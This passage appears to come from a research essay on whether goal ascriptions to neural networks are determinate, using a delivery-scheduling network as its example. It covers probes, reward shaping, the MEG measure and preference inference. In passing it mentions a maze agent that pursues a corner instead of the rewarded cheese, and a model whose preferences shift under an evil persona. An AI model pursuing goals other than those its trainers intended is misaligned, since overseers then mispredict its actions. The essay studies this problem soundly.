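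The first version of the test was too weak because its new sentences, which used familiar names, were not different enough to expose the map. The researchers say they don't know what leads such maps to generalize. For goals, even a large set of new inputs won't help if the rival ascriptions agree on all of them. A map trained on the day algorithm could generalize perfectly to next month's delivery slots if Mondays and Thursdays were still the cheap days. The test can also reject a correct ascription. If a network has memorized a list of preferred suppliers, a map that finds its preferences for some of them may fail on the others, because there is no general rule for the map to learn.

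Researchers can also train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and count only how much higher the trained network scores. By this standard, a nonlinear map's score of 100% on indirect object identification is no evidence, because it scores the same on a model with random weights. A related control trains the map on meaningless labels to see how much it can memorize. However, if a powerful map already scores 100% on the untrained network, the trained network can't score higher, even if it does implement the algorithm. Random networks also preserve a lot of information about their inputs, and training may teach later layers to use that information. An improvement shows that training changed something relevant, but the goal could still be either the day or the price.

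A different restriction, which Sutter and colleagues don't discuss, is to allow only readouts that the network's own later layers compute. In the case with four situations, suppose the next layer has a single neuron that outputs max(0, h − 2.5), and the network's choice depends only on that neuron. The neuron outputs zero when h is 1 or 2 and a positive number when h is 3 or 4. A cubic can still mark {1, 3}, but the network doesn't compute that cubic, so we can reject {1, 3} as the goal. Training has already fixed the later weights, so the researcher can't adjust the readout to fit a favourite hypothesis.

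This would still allow nonlinear readouts where the network uses them, such as the two neurons that picked out Monday and Thursday earlier. It would also help us tell whether the network's goal depends on the day or the price. If later layers use only the price, we can predict from their weights that the network will accept a cheap Wednesday before anyone has offered it one.

The restriction is harder to apply in a large network. Researchers still have to interpret the later layer, and if it has many neurons, a freely chosen weighted sum of them could again fit almost anything. To avoid this, they would have to use the weights the network itself applies to those neurons, and then interpret the layer after that. Repeating this for each layer ends at the network's final output, which shows whether the network accepts a slot but not why. The restriction could also miss a goal that a language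 model evaluates over many steps by writing down intermediate conclusions and rereading them, because no readout within a single pass through the layers would contain the whole evaluation.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for two algorithms that always accept the same rosters, but less so for the delivery network, where a manager who believes in the wrong goal will mispredict what the network does on the first cheap Wednesday.

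## What would make a goal ascription determinate

A goal ascription is determinate if some fact makes it correct and its rivals incorrect, so we should first set aside rivals that differ only in wording, even if they sound incompatible. One person might say that the delivery network likes Mondays, and another that it dislikes every other day. If both mean that it ranks Monday first and the other days equal, both descriptions can be acceptable, and no delivery slot could show that one is right and the other wrong. But "Monday or Thursday" and "low prices" are real rivals, because a cheap Wednesday slot satisfies the second goal and not the first.

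### Different statements of the same goal

Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences. An active sentence and its passive version differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, in their account of reinforcement learning, the numbers in a reward function are the form of a goal, and a preference ordering over policies is its meaning. Rescaling the numbers changes the form but keeps the ordering.

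A less obvious example is potential-based reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards for making progress. We assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Over an endless run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

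Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out (provided the potentials don't grow without limit). The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and motivates herself by trying to beat the previous day's time. If she gives herself a point for every minute of improvement but loses none for slower days, she can alternate between 250 and 240 minutes and earn 10 points every other day forever, without getting any faster. Unless she also loses points for slowing down, the bonuses will change her goal.

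Two networks could therefore compute different numbers at every step and still have the same goal. One might score only a van's arrival, while the other also scores each street the van passes. A researcher who compared their readouts number by number would wrongly conclude that they have different goals.

The direction that represents a goal also depends on how a layer encodes the features. Suppose a layer stores two features, a and b, and the network prefers outcomes with a larger sum. The direction (1, 1) captures this preference, scoring the outcome (3, 1) as 4 and (1, 2) as 3. If another layer stores the same features but doubles b, these outcomes become (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the direction (1, 1) scores both of them 5. The direction (1, 0.5) restores the scores of 4 and 3. If the layer stores the cube of b instead, no direction reproduces the whole ranking, even though the network's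 preferences are the same.

A goal region picks out the same outcomes after a layer is recoded, as long as the recoding is invertible, meaning that different values stay different. "Monday or Thursday" picks out the same two days whether the layer puts the week on a circle, on a line or on seven separate axes. The theorem on alignment maps showed that unlimited recoding can make any algorithm fit a network, but recoding doesn't cause that problem here because we keep track of which outcome each point represents.

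So a goal statement has to rank outcomes correctly. Its vocabulary is a matter of convenience, though convenience can still be important. Abel and Ho point out that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because we can start by thinking of a dish. If two networks represented the same goal in these two ways, one might pursue it more successfully than the other.

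### Rankings that differ on new cases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a similar distinction, made by Amin and Singh, between two kinds of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. Representational ambiguity comes from rescaling the reward and is harmless. Experimental ambiguity arises because different rewards can explain the same behaviour in the environments observed so far. If the agent acts optimally, observing it in enough other environments removes this ambiguity.

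The delivery network's record is ambiguous in the experimental sense. Classifying slots by day of the week and as cheap or expensive gives 14 kinds. The record covers seven of them: cheap Mondays and Thursdays, which the network accepted, and expensive slots on the other five days, which it declined. It could accept or decline each of the other seven kinds, so 2⁷ = 128 goal regions fit the record. Two of these are "Monday or Thursday" and "low prices", which give opposite predictions for all seven unseen kinds. The network might also accept only slots with both the right day and a low price, or any slot with at least one of them.

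Each new kind of slot we test halves the number of candidates. If the network accepts a cheap Wednesday, 64 regions remain, and "Monday or Thursday" isn't among them. After seven tests, only one is left, provided the network chooses consistently. But this settles the goal only in terms of days and two price levels.

### The case against objective measurement

Suppose every slot so far was in the morning. The network might aim for Mondays and Thursdays, or only for the mornings of those days. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* calls this the problem of granularity. In its example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want this piece or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or claim it for later. Any goal described as a list of conditions has a rival with one more condition. The paper argues that we can't generally tell such rivals apart without exact definitions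 of goals, which are impractical outside toy examples. This is one of its reasons for concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Many of these questions have answers, though others may have none. Offering the network a Monday afternoon would settle the one about mornings. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of them the person believes. Smith and colleagues call this "indeterminacy of translation", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher W. V. Quine. They conclude that there is a limit to how precisely we can state beliefs, not that beliefs are meaningless.

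Goals could also be coarse-grained. The delivery network might clearly rank Mondays above Wednesdays but have no settled preference between a van that arrives just before midnight on Monday and one that arrives just after. Such coarseness limits how specific a correct goal ascription can be. But "Monday or Thursday" is still a better ascription than "low prices" for a network that declines every cheap Wednesday delivery.

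*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also argues that goals depend partly on the environment. A mouse could be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. Similarly, suppose two networks have identical weights and accept a slot when their first input is 1 or 4. In the first network's warehouse, that input is the day of the week, and in the second's, it is the number of a loading dock. The first network selects Mondays and Thursdays and the second selects docks 1 and 4, but nothing in their activation spaces distinguishes them.

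This is a good objection to reading goals from activations alone, but not to the objectivity of goal ascriptions, since where an input comes from is as much a fact as the value of a weight. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) offers two responses to the corresponding problem about meaning. We can include facts about the environment when we interpret a system, or limit ourselves to "narrow content", which depends only on the system's internal states. For both warehouses, the narrow description would be that the network accepts values 1 and 4 of its first input.

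### What the failed weight probes show

The remaining argument concerns multiple realisability. Systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, so they need not share any internal pattern. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* supports this by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. Linear and nonlinear probes then had to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, the probes did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, though it acknowledges that the result could reflect the probes' limitations.

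Raw weights are unusually difficult to probe. If a network has a hidden layer of ten neurons, we can reorder them in 3,628,800 ways without changing its output, as long as each neuron keeps its own connections. Networks that do the same thing can therefore have very different lists of weights, and a probe would have to learn to ignore these differences from at most 1,000 examples. In a linear network, we can multiply the layers' weight matrices together to get one matrix that determines everything the network does. If the two tasks required different matrices, the weights did contain the answer, and the probes failed to extract it.

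This problem mostly disappears when researchers probe the activations of a single network, because its neurons stay in the same positions for every input. Arghal and colleagues located the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations with an average error of less than two steps, even on 15 × 15 grids. The failure on raw weights therefore gives little reason to expect that probes will fail on activations.

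The location of the goal square changed from one grid to the next, so the probe had contrasting examples to learn from. A lasting goal, such as reaching whichever square the prompt names, is the same for every grid, so a researcher can't train a probe in the same way to detect it within one network. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations encode the attitudes active at the moment, while its weights encode the ones it has all the time. If so, the weights are a reasonable place to look for a lasting goal. But the experiment casts doubt on whether researchers can learn a code for goals from some networks and use it to read the weights of others. They might still discover a lasting goal by studying how one network evaluates many different outcomes.

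The experiment is also weak evidence about goals in the sense used here, since the small networks only sorted points into classes and didn't rank outcomes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* itself accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics in suitable settings. It asks researchers to state the assumptions of their models and to treat the result as a measure of how well a model fits a system.

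### What a feature does in the network's choices

What kind of fact could make "Monday or Thursday" correct and "low prices" incorrect? Philosophers have asked the same question about people. David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson posed a harder version in which we know only how the person behaves. Chalmers proposes a version for AI that starts from a system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment.

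Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of identifying a system's attitudes to propositions. Finding a feature for Monday would reveal a concept, but a goal is an attitude to a whole proposition, such as "the parcel arrives on a Monday". Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log" that lists such attitudes over time. His sample entries include the goal of winning a game of chess and an estimate that a certain queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning.

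To explain what would make an entry correct, Chalmers sorts theories of mental content by two principles, information and use. Under the first, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and under the second, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes rely mainly on information. In the delivery record, the right days and low prices always occur together, so correlations can't distinguish them. Chalmers also doubts that probing extends easily from beliefs to goals, because training a probe on goals requires independent knowledge of what the goals are.

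How a network uses its features is a more promising guide to its goals. Chalmers summarizes a classic principle on which a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. For the delivery network, this favours either the day or the price, depending on which its later layers use.

Looking at use can also show that both proposals are wrong. Suppose the network adds 1 for the right day and 1 for a low price, and accepts a slot if the total exceeds some threshold. Every accepted slot in the record scored 2 and every declined one scored 0, so any threshold between 0 and 2 fits. With a threshold of 0.5, the network accepts slots with either property, and with a threshold of 1.5, it requires both. The weights and the threshold therefore determine the goal in a case where the record leaves it open.

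But a feature that affects choices might represent only a means to the goal. The network could choose Mondays because it predicts lower prices then. Its later layers would then use the day, and a researcher who looked no further would mistake a clue about prices for the goal. Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave several interpretations open, and many theorists now combine use with information.

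A network may also have no feature whose role we can examine. Smith and colleagues suggest that an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for having a belief but isn't necessary, so a system we can usefully describe in terms of beliefs and goals might have no accessible representation of them. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations can prefer one move to another without storing a reason for the preference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites a similar finding in mice, whose brains tracked their progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

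A neural network that manages deliveries could have a separate rule for each of 300 suppliers, and these rules could together select the cheap ones without the network representing price. To decide whether low prices are its goal, we would have to look at how the rules work as a whole. If the network revised them when a supplier raised its prices, "low prices" could correctly describe its goal, but if the rules never changed, they would be more like habits.

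### Behaviour in new situations

Whether or not the network has explicit features, we can offer it a low-priced slot on a Wednesday. If it declines, "low prices" seems to be the wrong description of its goal. But choices depend on beliefs as well as goals. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets us predict the third. A network that wants low prices might decline the slot because it expects hidden charges on Wednesdays. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that it believes the quoted price is all it would pay.

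We can often interpret animals by assuming that they want food, safety or a mate, and then inferring what they believe from what they do. Smith and colleagues argue that this is harder with language models. We are much less sure what these models want, and their beliefs change easily with the context. A prompt that describes a new situation might change what a model believes, or the model might treat it as a request to play a role. A test meant to vary only the price could therefore also change the model's other beliefs or lead it to play a role.

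Past behaviour is also a limited guide to new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how an agent will behave in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a model of the world guides its behaviour. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. According to Arghal and colleagues, the result shows that gaps between the agent's model and the real environment, and shifts to unfamiliar conditions, limit goal inferences.

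Their own experiments show how hard it is to tell preferences from mistakes. In one grid, GPT-OSS-20B had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. The model might value keys slightly or wrongly expect them to help, and researchers would have to change its beliefs about keys to find out which.

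### Predictive success

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the hypothesis is that it values getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at −1. For each level of success a mouse could have, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. It then selects the one that best predicts the real mouse's moves, which here is the policy of going towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The average log probability this policy gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives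 ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the goal it describes, and it doesn't change the MEG score either. But MEG also gives the same score to a utility function and its opposite, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 for cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance could fix this.

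On the delivery record, "Monday or Thursday" and "low prices" have the same MEG because they predict the same choices. Predictive success can distinguish them only if we include new situations. On a strict version of Dennett's view, if two ascriptions would predict equally well in every possible situation, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. That seems acceptable, since the disagreement would not affect what anyone should expect the network to do.

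MEG can also be higher for a goal that is too narrow than for the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid world in which the goal region contained one, two, three or four squares. As the region grew, MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of deliberate aim. The score stayed higher when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did. Similarly, if the delivery network always took the earliest acceptable day and could always get a Monday, MEG would be higher for "Monday" than for "Monday or Thursday". Observing the network in a week when Monday was unavailable would reveal the error.

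One of their theorems states that if a decision affects one variable only through another, the agent's MEG for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its MEG for the final one. Suppose the network chooses the day and the day alone determines the price. Its MEG for the day must then be at least as high as its MEG for the price, even if it cares only about price. Treating the day as the goal does not harm predictions of its choices under those prices, but it could mislead us when the prices change.

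The result also depends on which variables the researchers include in the utility function. If they allow any utility function over the network's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, since we can always say that the network wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes. They hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would combine behaviour with evidence from inside the network. But the last hidden states already contain the decision, so a flexible utility function over them could again describe the network as wanting whatever it is about to do.

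*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a further difficulty for settings with several agents. If one mouse moves away from the cheese while another is watching, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, we have to know what each mouse expects the other to do. The same would be true of a delivery network that bargains with suppliers who have learned its habits.

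### The simplest adequate description

We can choose between goals with the same record by preferring the simpler one. This helps with most of the 128 regions. "Low prices, except on Fridays and Sundays" is more complicated than "low prices" in any ordinary vocabulary, so we would want a reason to believe it. But "Monday or Thursday" and "low prices" are both short, and which is shorter depends on the language we use to describe them.

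Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can fail much more seriously. They study how to infer a person's preferences when the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning everything the person would do. They treat the policy as the product of a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. People make systematic mistakes, so we can't assume that the planner is perfect. But if we allow any planner, every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could produce the same actions regardless of the reward.

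Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such explanations. We can compute the policy from any planner and reward by applying one to the other, which takes only a short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always produces the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for each action the person actually takes and uses a planner that looks no further than the next action. A reasonable account of someone's wishes and biases contains more information than the policy, so it is likely to be more complex. Any reasonable account also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, with the opposite reward and a planner that tries to minimize reward.

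The last pair produces the same actions in every environment, so further observation can't eliminate it either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions that don't come from observation. For networks, the definition of a goal supplies one. If a goal steers action towards the outcomes it ranks higher, a network that reliably books Mondays can't have the goal of avoiding them. Chalmers thinks a similar principle is plausibly part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. The definition rules out the reversed goal, but we can't use it to determine which of the network's less obvious choices are mistakes. Simplicity is much more useful for choosing which goals to test first than for deciding which one the network has.

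### What training selected for

We could also ask which property training rewarded. According to Chalmers, teleological theories explain what a state represents by its correlations in the environment where evolution or learning shaped it. If the training program calculated the delivery network's reward from the price without using the day, that is a reason to say the network aims for low prices.

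But training can reward one thing and produce a network that pursues another. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. If low prices and the right days always occurred together in training, the delivery network could have learned to choose by day. A defender of the teleological view could say that it aims for low prices and uses the day as a clue. We can test this by offering it an expensive Monday slot and showing it the price. If it aims for low prices and understands the price, it should decline the slot. If it aims for Mondays, it should accept.

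Suppose, finally, that two training programs produce identical networks, one by rewarding low prices and the other by rewarding Mondays and Thursdays. In the same environment, the networks will make the same choice about every slot they are offered. A teleological theory could still assign them different goals. A manager can safely ignore this difference, though it would interest an engineer who wants to know how training produced the network. For predicting and controlling a network, its training history is a source of hypotheses about its goal, but the way it now evaluates outcomes is better evidence.

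### Goals that depend on context

Even complete knowledge of a network might not support a single goal ascription. Suppose a language model that books deliveries accepts cheap Wednesday deliveries when the prompt describes it as a careful buyer, but declines them when the prompt describes it as a warehouse manager. We could know exactly how it uses the day and the price under each prompt, and "low prices" would still be the correct goal only under the buyer prompt, and "Monday or Thursday" only under the manager prompt.

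A model's goals could realistically depend on the persona it is playing. Gemma's preferences between tasks changed when Gilg and colleagues told it to play an evil character. Those were immediate choices, but if a model's goals varied in the same way, no fact could make a goal ascription correct unless the ascription named the persona.
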